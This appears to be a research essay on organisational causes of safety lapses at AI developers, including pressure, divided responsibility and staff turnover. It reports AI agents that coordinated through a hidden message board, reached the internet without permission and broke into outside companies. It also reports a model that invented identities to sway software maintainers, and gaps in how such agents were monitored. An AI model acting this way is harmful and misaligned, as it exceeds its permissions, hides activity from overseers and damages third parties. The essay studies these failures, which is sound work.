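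The earliest well-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One anonymous source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team confirmed that the timetable had been tight but said the team had completed the work. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

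If the team did complete the tests, the GPT-4o launch clearly involved pressure, but it is doubtful that it involved a lapse. The launch party is stronger evidence of that pressure than the week of testing, because someone who books a party for a launch is assuming that the tests will be passed, and a tester who then finds a problem has to cancel it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Two years later, people testing new models for OpenAI described having days, and some had less than a week with o3, which was about to be released. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing times. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

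OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, particularly by automating its tests, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does make the number of days a poor measure of how much testing took place, since a program can run ten thousand questions overnight. But automated tests are best at finding problems that someone already thought to look for. Running them faster won't help find an unexpected ability that takes a person two months of playing with a model to notice.

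Neither newspaper could compare hurried releases with unhurried ones. At most, their reports show that OpenAI's testing got shorter while competition increased, and that some testers thought the two were connected.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The evidence from 2026 is better, because reporters saw some of the messages. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no new security measures in response.

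The exchange is a small example of how the burden of proof operates. The tests were a safety measure, meant to find out how dangerous the models were. But they also had to be finished before the models could be released, so a proposal to supervise the tests more closely looked like a further delay.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told The New York Times that the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and was changing its security practices but needed to move faster. He did not dispute the emails in the reported remarks. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to want the full messages, but it gives little reason to think the newspaper made them up.

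OpenAI published its own account of the attack, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. Much of it describes what the agents did, but it also gives dates on which people at OpenAI noticed something and decided how to respond.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an internal software service crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they found and informed the supplier. OpenAI resumed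 its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The agents were on the internet again the next day, and they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, about activity inside the company's own infrastructure, and on 20 July staff realised that their agents had probably carried out the attack. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

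OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and did so because of an alert about something else. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after anyone at the company first saw agents on the internet without permission. However, OpenAI disclosed its responsibility within about a day of discovering it, which is quick by the standards of most industries.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", though only in hindsight. That qualification is fair, because nobody outside the company knows how many alerts the on-call staff handled that month, or how many looked just like these and proved harmless.

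#### How much of this was due to the schedule?

There is good evidence for parts of the chain of events that would connect the two accounts, in which staff asked for better monitoring, executives refused because of the schedule, monitoring failed, and the agents attacked another company. OpenAI's technical report describes a review system that monitors what models do in the products the company sells, but that system was not running on the tests in July. OpenAI later applied it to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that more monitoring would have helped, although it isn't clear that the two employees had this kind of monitoring in mind.

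The link between the schedule and the attack is weaker. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so that model had no launch date to meet. The executives may have been thinking of other models when they wrote about releasing on time. If they declined to add monitoring to keep one model on schedule, they could easily have left every other model's tests unmonitored too, but this is a guess.

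OpenAI also seems to have been slow with security problems when no launch was at stake. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, told The New York Times that his team reported a flaw in September that exposed users' private chat logs. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports until he contacted friends at the company. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron, who had found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, said that the company first objected to their methods. If OpenAI handled these reports as poorly as it handled the employees' emails, the common cause could be a security team that has too much to do or dislikes criticism, and the schedule that executives blamed might not be the real cause.

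Pressure explains even less well why the leaders handling the crash lacked information that other staff already had. By 5 July, one group of staff had seen the message board in May and another had traced an alert to it in June. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board, or see the significance of the agents' communications, when they dealt with the crash. They restarted the evaluations without that information. This looks like structural secrecy. A later deadline wouldn't have informed those leaders of the May sighting.

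METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't settle how much the schedule mattered. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices trying to understand why the agents behaved as they did. To explain the people's behaviour as well, they would have had to interview managers and read their emails.

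Some of the people best placed to answer this question have since left, including three safety team members who were involved in investigating the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers their firing. Other insiders chose to go public. David Robinson published a resignation essay in October 2026, and in November Axios reported on fears among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such accounts can point to decisions worth investigating, but they overrepresent critics, because employees who think the testing is fine have no reason to resign over it or call a reporter.

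#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In its technical report, it promised tighter limits on network access, regular automated security tests, and more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It also promised to centralise its response to incidents, which might help one team's leaders learn what another team has seen.

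Press accounts of the two employees' emails suggest that they had asked for roughly this, more monitoring during tests. OpenAI was evidently able to do it, and to find the time, once it had a reason that nobody in the company could dispute.

### Pauses under the same competition

OpenAI's response after July shows that competition does not make lapses inevitable. It held back the first Astra model during August while it reviewed its safety practices. In September, it halted training and evaluation for 11 days after a model got past the new safeguards. It then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to The New York Times.

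That last decision is the hardest to reconcile with the view that pressure explains nearly everything. Earlier in the year, employees had warned executives about security and were told that the schedule came first. In September, researchers at the same company warned about security and the company gave up a release. It still had rivals, and stopping was, if anything, a bigger sacrifice than before, since it meant shelving a finished model.

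The pauses show that a developer in a race can stop, so pressure does not make lapses certain. It may still make them more likely, which is all that the studies of drugs and injuries support. Most drugs approved in December were presumably safe, and most companies that barely met their forecasts did not have a disaster.

Much besides the competition had changed by September. Agents had attacked a real company, the story had been in the news for weeks, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI while other states had asked it to preserve documents. At least for a while, an executive who wanted to release a doubtful model would again have had to justify the risk. This matches Caskey and Ozel's finding on insurance premiums, that pressure did less damage at companies that paid more for the consequences.

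Counting pauses can also mislead, because companies have good reason to announce a pause made for safety and to keep quiet about one they considered and rejected. Outsiders therefore see the pauses but not the rejected proposals. The emails that reporters saw are a rare record of such a rejection, and they became public only because the attack led people to investigate.

All of OpenAI's pauses came after July, when it had already learned what could happen if it carried on. A pause by a developer that had a close rival behind it and had not just suffered an embarrassing incident would be much stronger evidence that companies can resist the pressure to ship. Anthropic's safety policy once contained a pledge to stop in roughly those circumstances, but the company dropped it in February 2026, Semafor reported.

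## Does decentralised responsibility predict lapses?

In July 2026, the leaders who restarted OpenAI's cyber evaluations lacked information that other staff had held for weeks. Several groups had dealt with those tests, and each had seen only part of the problem. Launch dates can't explain that gap, and dividing work this way could cause lapses even at a company in no hurry.

There is less quantitative evidence on decentralised responsibility than on pressure. Researchers studying deadlines can compare drugs approved just before a deadline with the rest. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who holds which safety duty at which firm, and organisation charts often don't show who makes the decisions. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and investigations of known failures, although researchers have measured a few parts of the process.

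### How a shared check goes missing

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test a model's hacking skills. The developer's testers assume the contractor has sealed off the test network, because the contractor built it. The contractor assumes the developer's security team is watching the traffic, because the model belongs to the developer. The security team assumes someone would have told them if a test needed watching. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody has checked the network.

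The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was writing about blame after the event, and a company where blame is very hard to assign could still have very few failures. Sharing a duty makes lapses more likely only if it changes what people do beforehand.

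Decentralised responsibility might lead to lapses by making each reviewer less careful. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of faults. Three equally careful reviewers with independent mistakes would all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and misses half the faults, all three will miss 12.5%, which is more than the single careful reviewer would miss. The extra reviewers do harm once each of them misses more than about 46%. That is a large drop in care, so extra reviewers should usually help, unless they all make the same mistake because they have read the same summary.

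People also leave things out when they hand work over. If each handover preserves 90% of what the next person needs to know, only 59% remains after five handovers. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested whether better handovers prevent failures by training junior doctors at nine children's hospitals to hand over patients in a standard way. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. This is useful evidence that poor handovers cause some failures, but the study had no control group, so something else may have improved at the same time. The fall in errors was also statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals.

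Finally, people who notice a problem may not be able to report it to anyone who is obliged to act. For example, a tester who suspects that the network is open might tell her manager, who emails the contractor, who opens a ticket. The test keeps running, although all three feel they have done their duty by passing the concern on.

### What AI developers think is their job

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Engineers build most AI systems from parts that other people made. The interviewees often thought someone else should answer the questions in ethics guidelines, usually whoever came before or after them in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people take responsibility for the components they control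 and may ignore harm elsewhere.

Earlier interviews in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had a similar result. The developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, was a partial exception and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Perhaps developers find it harder to leave a risk to someone else when they can picture the person it would hurt.

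These are findings about attitudes. An engineer who thinks safety is the customer's job may still test thoroughly, and neither study counted lapses.

Customers often can't compensate for this, because they may not know an AI system's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when parts from different companies interact. Better communication would help with the first problem but not with the other two, where nobody knows about the risk.

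### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI was developing GPT-4, and Microsoft, its largest investor, wanted to use OpenAI's models in the Bing search engine. The two companies shared a review body called the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff prepared detailed documents on the model's risks for the board, and Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of any product that used the model. According to the paper, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4.

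Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance division, gave a different account to The New York Times in June 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald). He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

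Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record, but she did not mention India in her reported remarks. Microsoft's denial made the claim easy to discount. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, that Microsoft had denied it, and that readers hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed.

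In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in a New Yorker investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

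Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft confirmed after publication that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If that is right, Kokotajlo was correct about the model and Microsoft's 2024 denial was false. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel has rejected a set of allegations about Altman that included the India test.

#### Was it circumvention?

Putting a model in front of real users of a search engine seems to count as downstream deployment, which Microsoft's own description of the board covers, even if Microsoft could argue that a small test is not a release. The board may not have existed in its later form at the time of the test, however. In 2024, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, although Microsoft had earlier dated the board's processes to 2021. Both statements could be true if the body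 changed its form and kept its procedures, but it is still unclear which body should have cleared a test in 2022.

If Microsoft knew that it needed clearance and went ahead against OpenAI's advice, it circumvented the clearance process, and confusion over responsibility had little to do with the original decision. Decentralised responsibility better explains why nobody stopped the test or the wider release that followed. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft that the chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers. OpenAI understood the model but did not control the product, and most teams at Microsoft, which did control it, could not see inside the model.

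Information from India also seems to have had little effect. Fortune (2023) found that the chatbot had apparently been hostile to users there months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft said at the time that the Indian tests had used "earlier models". Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the tests or what it learned from them.

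#### A ban that stopped at the company's edge

Another case from the same partnership may not have broken any rule. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure* relays a Wired report that the US Department of Defense used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service in 2023, while OpenAI's policies still prohibited military use. Microsoft would not confirm that the Pentagon had used the service, but said the service was subject to Microsoft's terms.

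If Wired is right, a customer could avoid OpenAI's ban by getting the same model from a different company, perhaps without anyone breaking a rule that applied to them. Dividing a duty between companies can leave activities that no rule covers, and what happens in those activities won't be counted as a lapse.

### One contractor, several developers

Most developers can't build every dangerous-capability test themselves, so they hire specialists. One is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the test environments in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026, and in an incident OpenAI reported on 4 August that was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

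The Anthropic incidents are the best documented. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review found three models had compromised real systems at three organisations during a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a player hunts for information that the testers have hidden on another machine. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and that the package ran on 15 systems.

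The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations and went public on 30 July, at least three months after the first break-in. A competitor's disclosure had prompted the search.

Routine spot checks might well have missed the problem. If each of the three organisations was affected by a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of those three runs. An automatic alarm on unexpected internet traffic would have been much more useful, but someone would have had to be assigned to install it and respond to it.

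#### Whose network was it?

The companies roughly agree on what went wrong. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* quotes OpenAI blaming a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, and Anthropic saying its models reached the internet while using Irregular's environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular replying that what happened was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open.

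Even if all of this is accurate, it is unclear who should have checked that the network was closed. Irregular ran the environment. The developers chose Irregular, supplied models that they knew could hack, and had at least as much reason as Irregular to want the models contained. This was a lapse if a contract or company policy required someone to confirm that the network was closed, and a gap in the rules if none did.

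The word "misconfiguration" describes a fault without mentioning a person. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, cites Cooper's argument that people can use the inevitability of bugs in machine learning as an excuse. People can make the same excuse for a wrong network setting, but it is weaker because somebody can check a setting before the test starts.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) attributes the "nobody's fault" atmosphere of AI supply chains partly to poor record-keeping. That doesn't fit Anthropic's case very well, because the company had kept enough records to reconstruct the incidents months later. The problem seems to have been that nobody was looking for this kind of event at the time.

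#### One mistake or three?

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are closer to one piece of evidence than three if the same contractor's mistake lay behind them all, so counting lapses by developer could overstate the evidence. Outside testers are supposed to make checking more independent, but when competitors all use the same tester, a single error can affect most of the industry.

The incidents should not all be attributed to Irregular, however. ITPro writes that every incident disclosed so far involved Irregular's environment, but ComplexDiscovery distinguishes the Irregular incident at OpenAI from the Hugging Face attack. ComplexDiscovery also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that no model had escaped. Google's models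 have also escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems, according to The New York Times. Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, but that alone doesn't show that Irregular was involved in Google's incident.

Anthropic announced its remedies on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the riskier environments in which it trains models by trial and error. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions stronger security protocols and organisational changes. A halt stops the immediate danger, but preventing a recurrence depends more on whether the new arrangements assign responsibility for confirming that a network is closed.

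### Unreviewed changes to Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that at about 3:15 one morning someone had altered the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change broke company policy and bypassed the code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

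In an earlier, similar incident in February, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

The May incident is unusually clear evidence of circumvention, because xAI itself said that it had happened, but it is much weaker evidence about decentralised responsibility. xAI had a review and a clear rule, but one person with enough access could ignore the rule. A technical lock on the prompt would have helped, but naming a single owner would not have if other people could still edit it.

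xAI's explanation was also convenient. An unauthorised act by an unnamed employee reflects better on a company than an authorised one, and no outside investigator has confirmed what happened.

Decentralised responsibility is a better explanation of a third incident. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The update had been live for 16 hours. Reviewing prompt changes can't catch a fault introduced through other software, and the engineers who work on that software may not feel responsible for what the chatbot says.

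### Wells Fargo's separate risk staffs

Banks have divided safety duties for much longer than AI developers have. In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million after employees opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, which included 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. They published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017.

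Wells Fargo told its division heads to run their divisions as if they owned them, and each division had its own risk staff. In the Community Bank, which ran the branches, the senior risk officer answered mainly to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt. Employees were opening false accounts to meet Tolstedt's sales targets, and risk staff who wanted to challenge those targets had to challenge her. The chief risk officer for the whole company had limited authority over the division's risk staff.

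Several corporate departments also saw parts of the problem. Human resources handled each dismissal separately. The lawyers focused on the legal risk of particular cases. The auditors tested whether the bank's controls caught offenders, and generally concluded that they did. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years for this kind of misconduct, but none of these departments thought it was their job to ask why so many employees were doing the same thing.

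OpenAI's staff also dealt with the warnings before the July attack one at a time. Someone who handles each case competently can still miss the pattern, especially if her manager judges her work by the cases she closes.

The directors thought that the root cause of the false accounts was the sales targets and the pressure to meet them, and that the decentralised structure let the division's leaders resist correction for years. On that reading, decentralisation predicts how long misconduct lasts better than it predicts whether it starts.

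Their account deserves some caution, because it suited the board to put most of the blame on a division and its former head. The investigation also had no comparison group. Wells Fargo had the same structure when people regarded it as one of the best-run banks in America, and other banks have decentralised without a similar scandal. A better study would test, across many banks, whether misconduct varies with whom the risk officers report to.

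### Uber's missing safety manager

Uber's self-driving unit is a closer match for an AI developer because it was testing new software and set most of its own rules. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

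The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not enabled the software to brake hard in an emergency, partly because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily. Uber relied on the human operator to step in. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system, but Uber switched that off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations.

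The operator was looking at her phone. A few months earlier Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody was sitting beside her to notice. Managers could have used video from inside the cars to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely did.

Each decision was defensible if another safeguard worked. The software could do without emergency braking if the operator was alert, and one operator might be enough if a manager was checking the videos. The unit had no safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, so no one was responsible for noticing that, together, these decisions made safety depend on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

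The investigators gave the operator's inattention as the immediate cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, which they attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminally charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is the problem of many hands in its original sense, because the last person to handle the system was the easiest to blame, although other people had made it depend on her.

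Uber's case shows how having no one responsible for safety can matter, but we can't calculate a rate of fatal crashes from it alone. We would also need to know how many other self-driving units had no safety manager in 2018, and how many miles they drove without a fatal crash.

### The closest thing to a measurement

Drug manufacturing provides some statistical evidence. John Gray, Enno Siemsen and Gurneeta Vasudeva (2015), in *Colocation Still Matters*, found that American drug plants that shared a site with their company's research and development met quality requirements better, on average, than plants that were separate from it. This is consistent with information being lost when the people who design a process work apart from the people who run it.

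However, distance is only a rough substitute for divided responsibility, because teams in different cities may have a clear agreement about who stops production, and teams on the same corridor may each think the other is in charge. Companies also choose which plants to put next to their laboratories, and may choose the ones they trust most.

### The case for local control

A good argument for decentralisation is that the people closest to a hazard usually understand it best. The night before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers who had worked on the booster joints wanted to delay it, and more senior people overruled them. A central reviewer who sees forty models a year may know less about each one than the team that built it. If she has to approve everything, she will probably start to rely on summaries, and teams will learn what to write in them to get approval.

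Microsoft makes a version of this argument. Sarah Bird, its chief product officer for responsible AI, said in Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential* that the company had made its corporate AI policies "more high-level" so that engineering teams could innovate within regulations. A broad rule can apply to unforeseen products, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper and leaves more of the judgement to people who want the product to ship.

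Central review can fail too. The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body with authority over both OpenAI's and Microsoft's releases, but Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That is one critic's impression, and the models the board approved may have deserved approval. But if he is right about India, the board did nothing even after it learned that Microsoft had bypassed it. Wells Fargo's corporate auditors were also central, and they were reassured by controls that caught individual offenders.

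Adding reviewers can therefore make the problem worse. *What's my role?* cites Thompson's proposal to create more oversight bodies and to give conflicting duties to different people. Separating duties would have helped at Wells Fargo, where the same executive set the sales targets and supervised the risk officer. Adding bodies is riskier, because each one is another group that everyone else can assume has checked.

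An organisation can keep local knowledge and still make people responsible for stopping unsafe work. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. They reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations if they saw something dangerous. This arrangement gives many people the power to stop work, and none of them can say that it was someone else's responsibility. However, the researchers chose carriers for their success, so the study selects cases by outcome, as studies of disasters do. A navy also has no product to sell, unlike an AI developer.

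*No One to Blame* (2026) is too pessimistic in treating accountability as unachievable when several teams or levels of management share responsibility. A company can divide the work among several teams and still name one person who must confirm that a test network is closed, while letting anyone who finds it open stop the test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a similar approach to supply chains, keeping one primary responsible party while assigning duties to others according to what they know and control.

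The number of teams is probably a poor predictor of lapses. A better one might be whether the people involved in a test, asked separately beforehand, agree on who has to check the network and who has to stop the work. No AI developer has published a comparison of such agreement with lapses, and it would need to include the many tests in which nothing went wrong.

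## Do turnover, fast growth and reorganisation predict lapses?

Everyone involved in a model test may agree on who has to check the network, but then two of them might leave, the team might triple in size, or a reorganisation might move the test to another department.

When people leave, they take with them the knowledge of why a rule exists. For example, a checklist might tell staff to repeat the biology tests whenever engineers adjust how a model refuses requests, because the engineer who wrote that instruction once saw a small adjustment undo a safeguard. Two years after she leaves, the instruction could look like a formality, and a team short of time might drop it.

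Newcomers may not know that a check exists or how to do it. Growth raises the share of newcomers even when nobody leaves. If a company grows from 500 people to 4,000 in three years and keeps everyone, only 12.5% of its staff have been there for more than three years. A company of constant size would have to lose half its staff every year, at random, to end up with the same share. The growing company is still better off because all 500 veterans are there to answer questions, but each has seven newcomers to teach.

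Turnover also does more damage if the people most willing to object are the ones who leave. Suppose only three people on a ten-person testing team might speak up about a skipped step, each with an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 88%. If two of the three resign, the team loses only 20% of its members, but the chance falls to 50%.

Lapses can also drive people out, so researchers have to show that the departures came first. Turnover could even prevent some lapses. A newcomer to a team that has tested out-of-date versions of its models for years may be the first to ask why, because she isn't yet used to the practice.

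### Phones built after payday

The best evidence on turnover comes from a factory in China that assembled mobile devices for a large electronics company. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) traced nearly 50 million devices to the assembly line that made them and the week they were made, then counted how many needed a repair or replacement over at least four years of use.

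The factory paid its workers monthly, and many waited for their money before quitting. On average, 2.9% of a line's workers quit in the week before payday week, and 9.3% quit in the week after. Devices made in the weeks after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than devices made in the weeks before. At that rate, a 5% failure rate would rise to about 5.5%.

Moon and colleagues used payday as a natural experiment, because it affects turnover for reasons unrelated to how well workers build phones. They estimated that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made phone failures 0.74% to 0.79% more common. The failures can't have caused the turnover, because the workers left before anyone had bought the phones.

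Payday might affect quality in other ways, for instance if workers stay out late after being paid, so the researchers looked at the other weeks separately. Lines that lost more workers than other lines in the same week still made less reliable devices, but the effect was smaller, at 0.2% to 0.4% for each percentage point of turnover. Even at the larger estimate of 0.79% a point, the 6.4-point rise in turnover accounts for only about 5%, or half of the 10.2% payday gap. So turnover probably causes failures, but something else about the pay cycle may cause them too.

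In the same data, a 50% heavier workload was associated with a 0.4% to 0.9% higher failure rate, roughly the same increase as for one extra percentage point of turnover. A backlog of unfilled orders made no detectable difference. These results cover only one product in one factory, but they are a reason not to assume that production pressure is more dangerous than turnover.

The company watched quality closely but hadn't noticed the connection, although the 2022 version of *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Moon and colleagues suggest that turnover did harm partly because new workers had less experience and partly because supervisors had to move people between stations and settle newcomers in. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think*, Moon adds that a company may quickly replace the people who leave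 without replacing the team they belonged to.

Every device in the study had passed the factory's tests. Test equipment gave each one a pass or a fail, so the result didn't depend on the experience of whoever was on duty. The faults that got through were presumably small assembly flaws, such as slightly weak soldering, that showed up only after months of use. The study is therefore evidence about unpractised work, not skipped checks. At an AI developer, where much of the testing depends on people's judgement, turnover might damage the checks as well as the product, but the factory's data can't show this.

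### Turnover in other workplaces

Across many kinds of workplace, the link between turnover and performance is weaker than the phone study might suggest. Park and Shaw pooled 110 independent samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found a correlation of −.15 between turnover and organisational performance. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* pooled 48 samples and found an average correlation of only −.03, though it was stronger in manufacturing. Turnover accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance by the first estimate and about 0.1% by the second.

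Park and Shaw also found that the correlation depends on why people leave. It was −.15 for resignations and −.17 for layoffs, but only −.01 for dismissals, which makes sense if companies mostly dismiss people who were doing the job badly. A single turnover figure can therefore hide the departures that do the most harm.

These studies measure performance by things like productivity, sales and profit. A company that skips safety checks might do well on all of them until something goes wrong, so a weak link with performance doesn't rule out a strong link with lapses.

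The larger and more recent *Collective turnover*, which covers 159 studies, also finds that turnover is associated with worse performance, though the relationship isn't linear. It also finds that one departure can prompt others. If five members of a safety team resign within a month, one may have left because of how she judged the company, and the other four because she left. In that case, outsiders who treat the resignations as five independent warnings would be overcounting.

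### Companies that outgrow their controls

Accounting research comes closer to measuring companies' internal checks directly. A *material weakness* is a flaw in a company's checks on its own accounts serious enough to let a large error through. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, studied 779 companies that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker and more complex than others, and were more likely to be growing rapidly or restructuring.

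Companies with weaknesses across the whole firm tended to be small, young and short of money, while those with weaknesses only in particular accounts tended to be financially healthy but complex and changing fast. The leading AI developers look more like the second group. If the comparison holds, we should expect their checks to be good in some parts of the company and bad in others, which a single score for the whole company would miss.

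A material weakness is not a lapse, because a company can have a weak control and still keep accurate books. Detection bias is also likely. These companies disclosed their weaknesses soon after the Enron scandal, when auditors were looking hard for problems, and a restructuring gives auditors a reason to look harder.

Departures at the top may also be a warning sign. Audit Analytics' *Predicting Material Weakness* describes a model based on events such as late filings, changes of auditor and departures of chief executives or finance chiefs. Of the 25 companies that the model rated most likely to report a material weakness, 23 did so the following year. The events came before the reports, so this is a true prediction. However, Audit Analytics is describing its own product, and the figure leaves out companies that the model rated as safe but that then reported a weakness. Filing late is also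 close to admitting that something is wrong with the accounts, so the departures may add little to the prediction.

Nearly all AI developers are young and growing, so a researcher would probably learn less from comparing them than from checking whether lapses become more common in a team after it doubles in size.

### The missing bolts

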